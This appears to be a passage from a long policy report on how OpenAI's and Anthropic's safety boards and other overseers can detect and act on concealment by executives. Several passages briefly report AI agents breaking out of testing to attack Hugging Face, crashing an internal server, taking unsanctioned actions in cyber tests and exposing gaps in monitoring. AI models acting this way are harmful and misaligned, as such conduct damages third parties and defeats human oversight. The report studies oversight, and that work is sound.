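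OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations to *Fortune* but gave no specifics (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

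The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In their letter to the SSC, Korbak and colleagues wrote that she had received that access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and had reported it within minutes when she accidentally opened a sensitive message. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three denied being the source of a leak to *The Information* about a technique that might make models harder to monitor.

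Outsiders cannot settle whether the three broke a reasonable rule, OpenAI enforced an unclear rule against people it found inconvenient, or both. Each side has described its own conduct in general terms, and OpenAI may have evidence it cannot publish without exposing more confidential information. The letter says the company was writing its policies on the investigation as it went along.

The letter also does not allege that executives hid any particular fact from the SSC. It mostly defends the three researchers' conduct and asks OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how staff may deal with outside groups. Balesni's work had involved discussions with board members as well as senior executives, so at least some directors were already hearing directly from safety staff. The alleged effect on colleagues therefore matters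 more to the board than the three dismissals. If researchers now avoid such conversations, directors will lose a source of information that management does not control.

The law would probably not have protected the three researchers for sharing information with an outside group. According to Nolan, Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, said that California protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. Bullock did not judge whether the dismissals were right because he did not know what the researchers had shared or with whom. It is less clear how the law would treat sharing information with a group that the company itself had invited in.

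An earlier dispute was just as hard to judge. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies discriminating against him.

David Robinson chose to leave OpenAI, announcing his resignation in an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3. He had written the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him writing that the company "has thrived by trial and error". He argued that this approach guarantees periodic failures, and that these are growing as the systems become more capable.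 OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch had reported no connection between his departure and the three dismissals.

Robinson criticized how OpenAI works, and much of what he criticized was visible from outside. He did not accuse anyone of hiding facts from the board. But he wrote the safety reports, so he would know which results had been hard to get and which paragraphs had caused arguments, and a safety board could learn a lot by interviewing him. He also has less to lose by answering because he has already resigned.

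### How far a board can protect its informants

A board can promise an informant secrecy, but that promise is hard to keep in a small team. If four people know about a test result and a director suddenly asks about it, the question alone leaves the chief executive with only four people to suspect.

The random checks that deter false claims can also protect informants, without extra work, by making it harder to tell which questions came from a tip. Suppose that informants tip off the board about 10% of hidden results, and that the board always follows up. If the board asks no other questions, every question points to an informant. If it also picks one in five of the remaining results at random, it will ask about 10% because of a tip and another 18% by chance. Only 10 in 28 questions, or about 36%, then come from a tip, so an executive who retaliated after every question would usually be punishing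 someone who had said nothing.

A board would need more power to protect people from dismissal, including a say in the decision, as with the removal of a head of internal audit. A safety board could require notice, with written reasons, before the company dismisses anyone who assesses dangerous capabilities or has used the reporting channel. In October 2026, such a rule would have put OpenAI's evidence in front of the SSC before the three researchers lost their jobs. The rule should still allow dismissals, because otherwise an employee in trouble over a real breach could file a report just to keep the job. A short delay and an independent review of the file would probably deter the worst abuses.

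The board should also see the totals. Wells Fargo's directors could have learned a great deal from a complete count of dismissals. A safety board could ask each quarter how many safety staff left, why, and how many had raised concerns before leaving.

None of this would stop colleagues from shunning an informant or other companies from declining to hire one. A board also cannot protect anyone after it has lost power. Two of the three directors who received Sutskever's memo agreed to leave the board within a week of the dismissal, and he later had to answer questions about the memo under oath. An employee deciding whether to write to a director has to consider whether that director will stay on the board long enough to protect them.

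## What the overseers of frontier developers can see, demand and stop

An employee who takes a concern to a safety board relies on the board to investigate it and act. OpenAI's SSC and Anthropic's LTBT have very different means of doing so. As far as outsiders can tell, the other large developers have only ordinary boards.

### Who sits on OpenAI's committee

The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so OpenAI wanted their agreement before it restructured in October 2025. Each agreed not to object in return for commitments, many of them about safety. California's commitments are in the memorandum that OpenAI signed, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a very similar set. Both sets require the SSC to remain a committee of the Foundation and the SSC's chair, Kolter, to stay off the Group's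 board.

When OpenAI set up the committee in its present form in 2024, Kolter's colleagues were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. Paul Christiano joined on September 9, 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the next year and a 15% risk in the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can't yet judge the committee that way, because its work is confidential.

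Like Kolter, Christiano sits only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI had promised California and Delaware to have a second such director within a year. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics of the restructuring, accepts that his appointment kept the promise about six weeks before the deadline, but points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. California's version refers to a "current" nonprofit director, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed, so a strict reader might say that an existing director should have left the Group's board. Delaware's version asks only for two directors who sit on one board.

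The overlap may affect safety decisions, even though the Group's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. A director who has just approved a sales plan on one board may be reluctant to delay the model it depends on when sitting on the other. Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that D'Angelo has a personal stake in Cerebras, a chipmaker with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the restructuring.

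Neither state's list of commitments specifies who can remove a committee member. A Delaware board can normally appoint and replace the members of its own committees, so six of the 11 directors could presumably remove Kolter or Christiano from this one, even if both voted against it. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but a change of members might not count as one.

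### What the committee must be told and may demand

Kolter has the strongest information rights of anyone on the committee. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, he may attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees. He must receive everything the company regularly shares with that board, and anything else it shares with the board about AI safety and security. California can take a dispute about these rights to a court in San Francisco. Kolter is not a party to the memorandum, so to enforce them he would need the attorney general's help or would have to rely on whatever contracts the Foundation has with the company.

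This right is limited by what the Group's directors receive. If executives keep a bad test result from the whole board, it won't be in the papers Kolter gets either. The right would have made little difference in 2023, when the outside directors' main complaints about the startup fund and ChatGPT's launch were that nobody had told the board. It protects the chair from being worse informed than the Group's directors, a real risk for someone who doesn't sit with them, but it doesn't make the directors better informed. The memorandum gives the right only to the chair, not to Christiano, though Kolter can presumably pass things on.

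The committee can partly make up for this by knowing which results should exist. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, lists the dangers OpenAI tests for and sets thresholds for each. A committee member who has read it can ask for a missing biology result without waiting for a tip. But when Not For Private Gain examined the framework in September 2026, OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025. By then the company had classed its forthcoming model Astra as having "critical" cyber capabilities. The framework did not yet specify any safeguards for models at that level, so the committee had no written standard for what should follow once a model reached it. OpenAI had said in August that it would add the safeguards.

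The Foundation has a broader right to demand resources. The company must supply the staff, research, models and tools that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. The SSC could use this right to have a researcher explain a test or have someone rerun it.

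This is a better right than most directors have, but it belongs to the Foundation, not the committee. If the company refused a request from Kolter, nine of the 11 people settling the dispute would also be directors of the company. Staff on loan from the company would not be independent, because its executives would still control their careers.

The Foundation could easily afford to hire its own analysts. Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's stake in OpenAI at close to $200 billion and reported that in March 2026 the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Ten analysts costing $1 million each would use 1% of that budget. The Foundation made its first full-time hires that month, but they were for grants and general operations. In September it still had no chief executive.

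Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, may not see a need for such analysts. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, he was asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He answered that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The business does run the tests, but it would be worrying if Taylor meant that it also checks them, because that is the job of the SSC, which belongs to the nonprofit.

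### When the committee can stop a model

Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of staff advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The SSC can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. A release therefore goes ahead unless the overseers step in.

This default matters when an executive withholds a result. If a release needs the committee's approval, members who are missing a document can wait for it, so the executive doesn't necessarily gain from withholding it. If a release needs only the absence of an objection, the executive does gain, because members have to notice the gap and object before the launch date.

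The memorandum seems to require the SSC's approval. It calls for a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, consistent with practice before the restructuring. OpenAI has not published that contract or explained which actions it covers, as Not For Private Gain complained. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company has to wait if the committee says nothing.

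Both states' terms also let the committee require extra safeguards or halt a release even if the model is below the company's own risk thresholds. An executive therefore can't dismiss a member's doubts by pointing to a passing score, and members can act on soft information, such as an evasive answer from the person who ran the test.

The committee's clearest power is over releases, but a model can do damage before its release. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. According to Not For Private Gain, agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. About 700 agents later took part in the attack. The committee oversees development as well as release, so it could perhaps have stopped the evaluations from restarting, but only if somebody had told it about the crash within three days and explained why it mattered.

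Perhaps nobody at OpenAI could have explained that in time. The company took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had already disclosed it. OpenAI has since put the SSC in charge of overseeing its investigation. For incidents like this one, a committee would need to hear about events before anyone can explain them, which is a lot to ask of part-time members.

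### The committee's record

At the *Musk v. Altman* trial on May 12, 2026, Kolter testified about two formal requests for delay and many informal delays. Field and Lopatto covered his testimony live for *The Verge*. The informal delays happened when the committee asked questions or wanted more data before a final review, according to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back.

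This sworn testimony is the best public evidence that a safety board has changed what a frontier developer did. It implies that the committee looks at models before release and that executives wait for its answers. The informal delays are perhaps more impressive than the formal ones, because a committee that can hold up a launch by asking for data doesn't need to win a vote every time.

But Kolter did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted. They could have been anything from a two-day wait for a missing appendix to a two-month wait over a dangerous capability. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much. Kolter also had some reason to present the committee as effective, because OpenAI was defending its governance in court. His testimony reveals little about concealment, since members can ask for more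 data only when they can tell that some is missing.

Later delays are no easier to interpret from outside. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model because of security concerns its researchers raised, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures* (2026). The public can't tell whether executives postponed a launch on their staff's advice or a committee blocked it. If the executives acted first, the committee had nothing to block, and its record would understate how well oversight was working.

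OpenAI could settle some of this without revealing secrets. The memorandum requires the company to publish a report on its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain asked it to disclose in the first report when the committee had required safeguards or delays, which incidents executives had told the committee about, and how much money and staff the committee had. The group also wanted confirmation that the committee's contractual rights would survive if OpenAI went public, which it was reportedly planning to do in 2027 or sooner.

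### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

The committee also depends on how the company organises its safety staff. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that, at the end of July, OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, but the newspaper did not withdraw its report.

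The newspaper reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI described research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two accounts disagree mostly about whether people arranged in this way are still a team. *OpenAI Report Card* places the change before the Hugging Face incident, but by the newspaper's dates the change came some weeks after the models had escaped.

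Either arrangement could work for the SSC. Specialists inside the teams that build models may hear of problems sooner than a separate group would. But Constantin noted that no single team now has the whole picture, and a part-time member who wants it must talk to several people or rely on Jain's summary. If the committee hears mainly from Jain, nearly all its safety information passes through one person the executives appoint.

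### Anthropic's trustees and the directors they choose

Anthropic's trustees deal less with individual models than with who runs the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January 2026. Besides choosing directors, the trustees advise the board and the company's leaders on the benefits and risks of AI, according to Anthropic's announcement of his appointment.

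Anthropic picked the first trustees, and the trustees now pick their own successors. They serve one-year terms and must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments, according to Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The three lawyers advised Anthropic on the trust's design, so they know it well but are not neutral. They present the short terms as a way for trustees to hold one another to account. Short terms also mean that a trustee who annoys the chief executive needs colleagues' votes within the year, after they have consulted him. He has no veto, and trustees with no money at stake may not care much what he thinks, but a five-year term would protect such a trustee better.

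The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, set out who held the seats on October 7, 2026:

- Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, held the two seats that ordinary shareholders fill.
- Yasmin Razavi held the seat that investors with preferred shares fill.
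- Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan and, by a process of elimination, Chris Liddell held three of the trust's seats.
- The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

The trust lost its majority because of the empty seat. When all seven seats are full, the trust's four directors can outvote the other three, but with only three trust directors the board can split evenly, and the chief executive breaks ties. A proposal to delay a model could therefore fail even if every director the trust had chosen supported it. loops notes that the chief executive can't break a tie if he has a conflict of interest, so he presumably couldn't do so in a vote on his own dismissal. But dismissing him would still take four of the six directors' votes, so the trust's three would need the support of Razavi, Daniela Amodei or the chief executive himself.

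The trustees could have filled the decisive seat at any time, and five months is not an unusually long search for a director. But appointing directors is their main power, and they had left that seat empty during the months before the company sold shares to the public.

That sale in November also changed who controls the board seats that the trust does not fill. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the seven co-founders hold a single special share, through a company they own, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Those matters include electing directors to these seats, so the founders can now fill all of them over outside investors' objections if they agree among themselves. The share also makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which Nasdaq exempts from some of its rules on independent directors. The board's independence therefore depends more on the majority chosen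 by the trust than it would if those rules applied in full.

The directors the trust has chosen mostly have business backgrounds. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell was finance chief at Microsoft and General Motors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Such directors may be quicker than a machine learning professor to notice an evasive budget or a chief executive who tells two people different things. They would need expert help to see that a test had measured the wrong things.

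### What the trustees can see and do

An agreement with the company gives the trustees a broad right to request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate to the accomplishment of the Trust's purpose", as Morley and colleagues put it. The company can refuse for certain reasons, of which the lawyers give two examples: protecting customers' confidential information, and avoiding clearly unreasonable expense or effort that manifestly outweighs the benefit to the trust.

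The second ground should rarely defeat a request about safety, because an executive could hardly call it an unreasonable effort to send the trustees a finished test report. The first ground is easier to apply too broadly. If a problem was discovered while a customer was using the model, the record would contain that customer's data, and the company could refuse to share it. Removing the customer's details would be a sensible compromise, but the trustees would have to trust whoever removed them.

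The right also covers resources, so the trustees could ask for a lawyer or a technical analyst. There is no public sign that they have permanent staff. If the company supplied the analyst, the trustees would have the same problem as the SSC, because their adviser would work for the people under review.

Without being asked, Anthropic must also give the trustees advance notice of certain key board actions that could materially affect the business or its organisation. loops gives two examples from the company's certificate of incorporation, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. These large transactions would be hard to hide for long anyway. As described, the requirement would not alert the trustees to a bad test result or a report of an escaped agent.

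Anthropic went further in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised that before going ahead with a model, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy would share their decision, the underlying report and any feedback with the board and the trust. Such a promise is useful because the trustees can tell when a report is late. It is weaker than an information right because the company can rewrite its own policy, which Anthropic has revised several times since.

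Even trustees who learned of a serious problem could not stop a release directly. They would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and the board would then have to give the order. If each step took a week, a model due out in ten days would be on sale before the board gave the order. The trust is better suited to slow problems, such as a chief executive whom directors have gradually stopped believing, than to a single hidden result. The threat of being replaced could still make directors take a trustee's phone call seriously.

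Choosing directors is the only publicly recorded use of the trust's formal powers. There is no public record of the trust removing a director or of Anthropic refusing it information, though either could have happened in private.

### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's designers did not want the trustees' power to be absolute. Morley and colleagues explain that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The majority required for this "failsafe" grows over time as the technology becomes more powerful. The company can also sue to enforce the trust's terms, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. Morley and colleagues do not mention any right to sue for the public, whose long-term benefit is part of the trust's purpose.

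How the trust can be overridden is less clear. In the September 2026 certificate, loops found nothing that would let shareholders override it, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz read the prospectus three weeks later and reported that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is consistent with the prospectus's cover, which describes a new class of shares for employees other than the founders. These shares carry votes on "certain limited matters" and have no economic rights.

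If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and staff could overrule its trust by a vote, much as a similar group reversed the OpenAI board's decision by revolt in 2023. A vote is more orderly and would not require anyone to threaten to destroy the company. The arrangement also keeps outside investors from overruling the trust by themselves, and employees can judge some claims about safety better than shareholders can.

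The arrangement offers less protection if the trustees are acting because a founder concealed something. The founders would be voting on a dispute about one of themselves, and most employees would know only what the company had told them. But Anthropic's employees, unlike OpenAI's, can sell shares on the stock market once any restrictions end, so their savings would depend less on whether the founder returned.

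Mowshowitz also expects the trust to become more powerful once enough founders have left. Until then, it is strongest when at least some founders agree with it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

The other large American developers have no comparable safety board that is publicly known. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the votes. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had sought a more independent legal structure, but Google turned them down. DeepMind has internal councils that review safety, but their members work for the company.

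Meta's Oversight Board has many of the features that safety boards lack, including its own staff and a trust to pay for its work, to which the company committed $130 million in 2019. But the board reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Meta's social networks, and has no power over the release of AI models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls a majority of the company's votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

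Microsoft has no controlling shareholder. A committee of its board reviews its policies on responsible AI but is not known to have the power to halt a model by itself. Elon Musk runs and controls SpaceX. His AI company, xAI, started as a public benefit corporation, gave up that status in 2024 and later became part of SpaceX.

The directors of all four parent companies have the usual board powers to overrule their executives, and some may have privately asked hard questions about a model. But a director who suspected concealment would have to persuade colleagues who also oversee other businesses, ranging from advertising to rockets.

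### Evaluators, auditors and regulators

Outsiders can also give overseers information that executives have not selected. In September 2026 OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and in November it named the first four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* assigns them to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The protocols cover a secure on-site workspace, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication timing.

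The rules on conversations with employees could prevent another dispute like the one over Korbak's contact with METR. If staff know beforehand what they may discuss with an evaluator, they have less to fear, and the company will find it harder to claim a breach afterwards. Cooling-off periods address the risk that evaluators might go easy on a company they hope to join.

Embedded evaluators would help the SSC most if they could bring it a finding before executives had commented on it. They wouldn't need to catch everything, because even a modest chance of exposure can deter an executive if the committee would act on the evaluators' findings. But the company set up this pilot and agreed to admit these evaluators, so a board shouldn't rely on it as it could on its own staff.

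According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is also willing to accept embedded evaluators, though it wants the whole industry to adopt the other measures it has discussed for slowing AI development. If the trustees helped choose the evaluators, they would gain a source of information about models that they now lack. The prospectus's cover mentions only the trustees' power to elect and remove directors.

In October 2026, METR reported that it had used such access to find gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

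An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Until then, these audits are voluntary. An annual audit comes too late to stop most releases, but it could show directors which checks the company had skipped, so that they could ask about those checks for the next model.

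The European Union's code of practice already asks signatories to assign board-level oversight of the most serious risks, either to a board committee or to a suitable independent body. It also calls for the people responsible to have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information, so a committee with no staff of its own has a good argument for getting some. OpenAI's May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework is meant to comply with the code and with California's SB 53, but Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. For example, it mostly applies to models released outside the company, so it would not cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

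Regulators can also help directors unintentionally. On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. A company that receives such a demand risks penalties if it leaves things out. It has to collect its records to respond, and directors can then ask for the same documents.

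California's attorney general can also monitor OpenAI through regular meetings. Under the memorandum, senior people from the business must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. The office can compare what the two groups say. The memorandum does not provide for similar meetings with the SSC, whose members would be best placed to tell the office about a test result that had arrived late.

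The table compares the two safety boards with the boards of the other four companies. "Published" means a company, its lawyers or a government has stated the fact in a document. "Reported" means the fact comes from testimony, journalists or outside commentators. "Unknown" means there is no reliable public account.

| Question | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's LTBT | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceX |
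|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on it? | Part-time Foundation directors, including Kolter and Christiano (published) | Trustees with no financial stake in the company (published) | Directors of the parent company (published) |
| Who can remove them? | Presumably the Foundation's board (unknown) | Fellow trustees, by not re-electing them after a year (published) | Shareholders; founders dominate the vote at all but Microsoft (published) |
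| What must it be told? | The chair gets whatever the Group's board gets on safety (published) | Advance notice of certain key board actions (published) | Any special duty to report on AI safety (unknown) |
| What may it demand? | Staff, research and models, through the Foundation (published) | Relevant information and resources, with exceptions (published) | Any right beyond those of ordinary directors (unknown) |
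| Does it have its own staff and budget? | No sign of dedicated staff (reported) | May request resources; actual staff and budget (unknown) | Any staff for overseeing AI safety (unknown) |
| What can it stop? | The release of any model (published) | No release directly, but it can replace most directors (published) | Any power to halt a model beyond that of the full board (unknown) |
| Who can overrule it? | Possibly the Foundation's board (unknown) | Founders and employees together (reported) | Controlling shareholders, except at Microsoft (published) |
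| What has it done? | Two formal requests for delay and many informal delays (reported) | Elected directors; one seat empty in October 2026 (reported) | Any intervention over a model's safety (unknown) |

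## When to intervene, and how strongly

A safety board with the power to act must still decide when to use it. Directors who act on the first complaint may punish an executive who concealed nothing, but if they wait for proof, it may come only after the harm is done.

### The case for speed and the case for patience

Delay can do harm even before an accident. McCauley testified that OpenAI's directors were hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). If the reports were true, waiting made concealment more common and harder to trace to one person.

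Directors who wait for conclusive evidence of danger might never act. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", according to live trial coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). She meant that there is no clear-cut way to test for safety.

In a letter to Altman after the Hugging Face break-in, US senator Blumenthal (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while" internally. There were apparently warnings, then, but the important ones are easier to pick out after an accident. The OpenAI team that noticed the agents' message board in May did not understand what it meant, and a director would hardly have done better.

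The best argument for patience is in *Governance and CEO Turnover* (Fisman, Khurana and colleagues, 2014). In its model, directors can tell bad luck from bad management, but shareholders blame the chief executive for both. Directors who fear their shareholders will therefore dismiss some able chief executives after an unlucky year and keep some poor ones after a lucky year.

Fisman and colleagues tested this on S&P 1500 companies between 1994 and 2007. They measured how well each board was protected from its shareholders, mainly by counting its legal defences against takeovers. The chief executives whom protected boards dismissed had been performing better than those whom other boards dismissed. Among companies that kept a chief executive who looked likely to be dismissed, those with protected boards later did better. Both findings are the opposite of what we would expect if protection only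 sheltered bad chief executives, because protected boards would then dismiss only the very worst performers and the people they kept would do badly.

The evidence is only suggestive. Fisman and colleagues counted nearly everyone who left before age 60 as dismissed, and some of their key results are statistically weak. They also accept that protecting boards from shareholders is, on average, bad for companies.

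Safety boards should benefit from this kind of protection, since investors cannot remove Anthropic's trustees or the members of OpenAI's SSC. But other people can still press these boards to act. Blumenthal asked OpenAI when the SSC had learned of the breaches and whether anyone had rejected its recommendations, and wanted answers within about two weeks. The questions are reasonable, but a board facing them might be tempted to dismiss someone before finding out who knew what.

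### Why three complaints may count as one

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a board puts the chance of serious concealment at 5%. Suppose also that each tip is four times likelier if the concealment is real than if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, each independent tip multiplies the odds by four. A chance of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Three independent tips raise the odds to 64 to 19, and the chance to

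64 / (64 + 19) ≈ 77%.

If all three people are repeating what one colleague told them, the second and third tips add no evidence. The odds are then 4 to 19, a chance of only 17%.

The two sets of complaints could look identical to a director. To tell them apart, she has to ask each person how they know and what they saw firsthand. By this standard, Sutskever's 52-page memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests, because so much of it came from Murati. Toner testified that a pattern of behaviour, rather than any one act, led to the dismissal. A pattern can be strong evidence, but if one person describes every incident, it still depends on that person's reliability.

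One good document can be stronger evidence of concealment than several complaints. If a dated log that contradicts an executive's statement is 50 times more likely to exist when he is concealing something, finding one raises the chance of concealment from 5% to 72%. Employees who dislike a chief executive may complain whether or not he is hiding anything. If each complaint is only 1.5 times more likely when the concealment is real, three independent complaints raise the chance from 5% to only 15%.

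The example also leaves out the employees who say nothing. Suppose each of eleven employees has a 20% chance of sending a tip if the concealment is real and a 5% chance if it is not. If one speaks and ten stay silent, the chance of concealment falls to about 4%, slightly below where it started. Directors should be wary of treating silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, though, because where employees fear for their jobs, most would stay silent in either case.

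### From a document request to a dismissal

How sure a board needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let p be the chance that the concealment is real, G the gain from acting if it is, and C the cost of a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile when the expected gain, pG, exceeds the expected cost, (1 − p)C. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C / (C + G).

If a mistaken dismissal does 1 unit of harm and a correct one brings 3 units of benefit, the board should dismiss only when the chance of concealment is above 25%. Three tips raise the chance well above that level if they are independent, but not if they come from one source. An unnecessary request for documents might do only 0.05 units of harm, which lowers the threshold to 1.6%. The board's starting estimate was 5%, so on these figures it should request documents routinely, before anyone complains.

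The same formula produces a ladder of interventions. The costs below are invented, and the gain is 3 throughout.

| Step | Cost of a false alarm | Chance of concealment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Request for documents | 0.05 | 1.6% |
| Direct interviews with staff | 0.2 | 6% |
| Outside inquiry | 0.5 | 14% |
| Delayed release | 0.7 | 19% |
| Leave of absence | 0.85 | 22% |
| Dismissal | 1 | 25% |

The order of these measures is not fixed. A three-day delay may disrupt the company much less than an inquiry that lasts months. A leave of absence keeps the chief executive away from witnesses and records during the inquiry, and he can return if cleared. But at a company that depends on its founder, employees and investors may react to a leave as they would to a dismissal.

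The lower steps are useful mainly because they change the board's estimate of how likely concealment is. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman presented three GPT-4 enhancements as approved, but Toner later learned that OpenAI's joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved only one of them. Asking for the written approvals would probably have exposed the discrepancy at once.

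Suppose the board puts the chance of concealment at 17% after one tip and asks for a test record. If the executive is concealing something, the record has a 60% chance of contradicting him, and if he is not, it has a 5% chance of appearing to contradict him. A contradiction raises the board's estimate to 72%, while a clean record lowers it to 8%. The request takes little effort, and either result settles for now whether to intervene strongly.

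But the request also warns the executive, as OpenAI's directors feared in 2023. If he can tidy the record first, so that it contradicts him only 10% of the time, a clean record leaves the estimate at about 17% and the board learns almost nothing. Routine requests reduce this problem because one more does not stand out. Taking logs directly from the company's systems also helps, as does having the company preserve its records before anyone asks about them.

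A company may also refuse a request for information. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained to Altman that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for. A board with a right to information could enforce its request, and an unexplained refusal would be a reason to move to a stronger intervention.

The threshold has other limits:

- It compares each step with doing nothing, not with a milder step. Suppose an outside inquiry secures a gain of 2 at a cost of 0.5. A dismissal then adds 1 to the gain and 0.5 to the cost, so the board should prefer it to the inquiry only when the chance of concealment is above 33%, not 25%.
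- It gives absurd answers when the possible harm is enormous. If a correct dismissal gained 100, a 1% suspicion would justify one, and the board would have to dismiss every chief executive on the first day. A successor might conceal things too, so the gain is only the difference between the two people.
- The costs and gains fall on different people. Employees and investors bear most of the cost of a false alarm, while the public receives much of the gain from a correct intervention. A board that counts only effects on the company will act too late.

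Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, so the formula is most useful for showing where directors disagree. Two directors who both put the chance of concealment at 20% may still disagree about dismissal because one expects it to make the company collapse, and they can discuss that fear directly.

### Before a training run, a release or a share sale

A board can stop a model at the lowest cost before its training run, because the company has not yet spent the money. There is little evidence at that point about what the model will be able to do, but the directors can ask whether they have every result from the previous model. Those results already exist, and the case for training a bigger model partly depends on them.

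Internal use needs a separate check, because models can do damage before release, as they did at Hugging Face. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). A safety board could ask for a report before a new model gets internet access or starts working in large teams of agents. Executives would find it harder to justify withholding a bad result at that point, since they could not claim that the board had no decision to make.

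Just before a release, the board has the most evidence and usually the clearest power to intervene. It also faces the most pressure, because customers and staff expect the launch. An executive who delivers a report the night before can make a careful director look like the cause of the delay. The board can avoid this by starting its review period on the day the last report arrives.

A pending share sale makes it more costly to dismiss a chief executive, as it did at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public on November 19, 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Dismissing the chief executive the week before would have put that money at risk.

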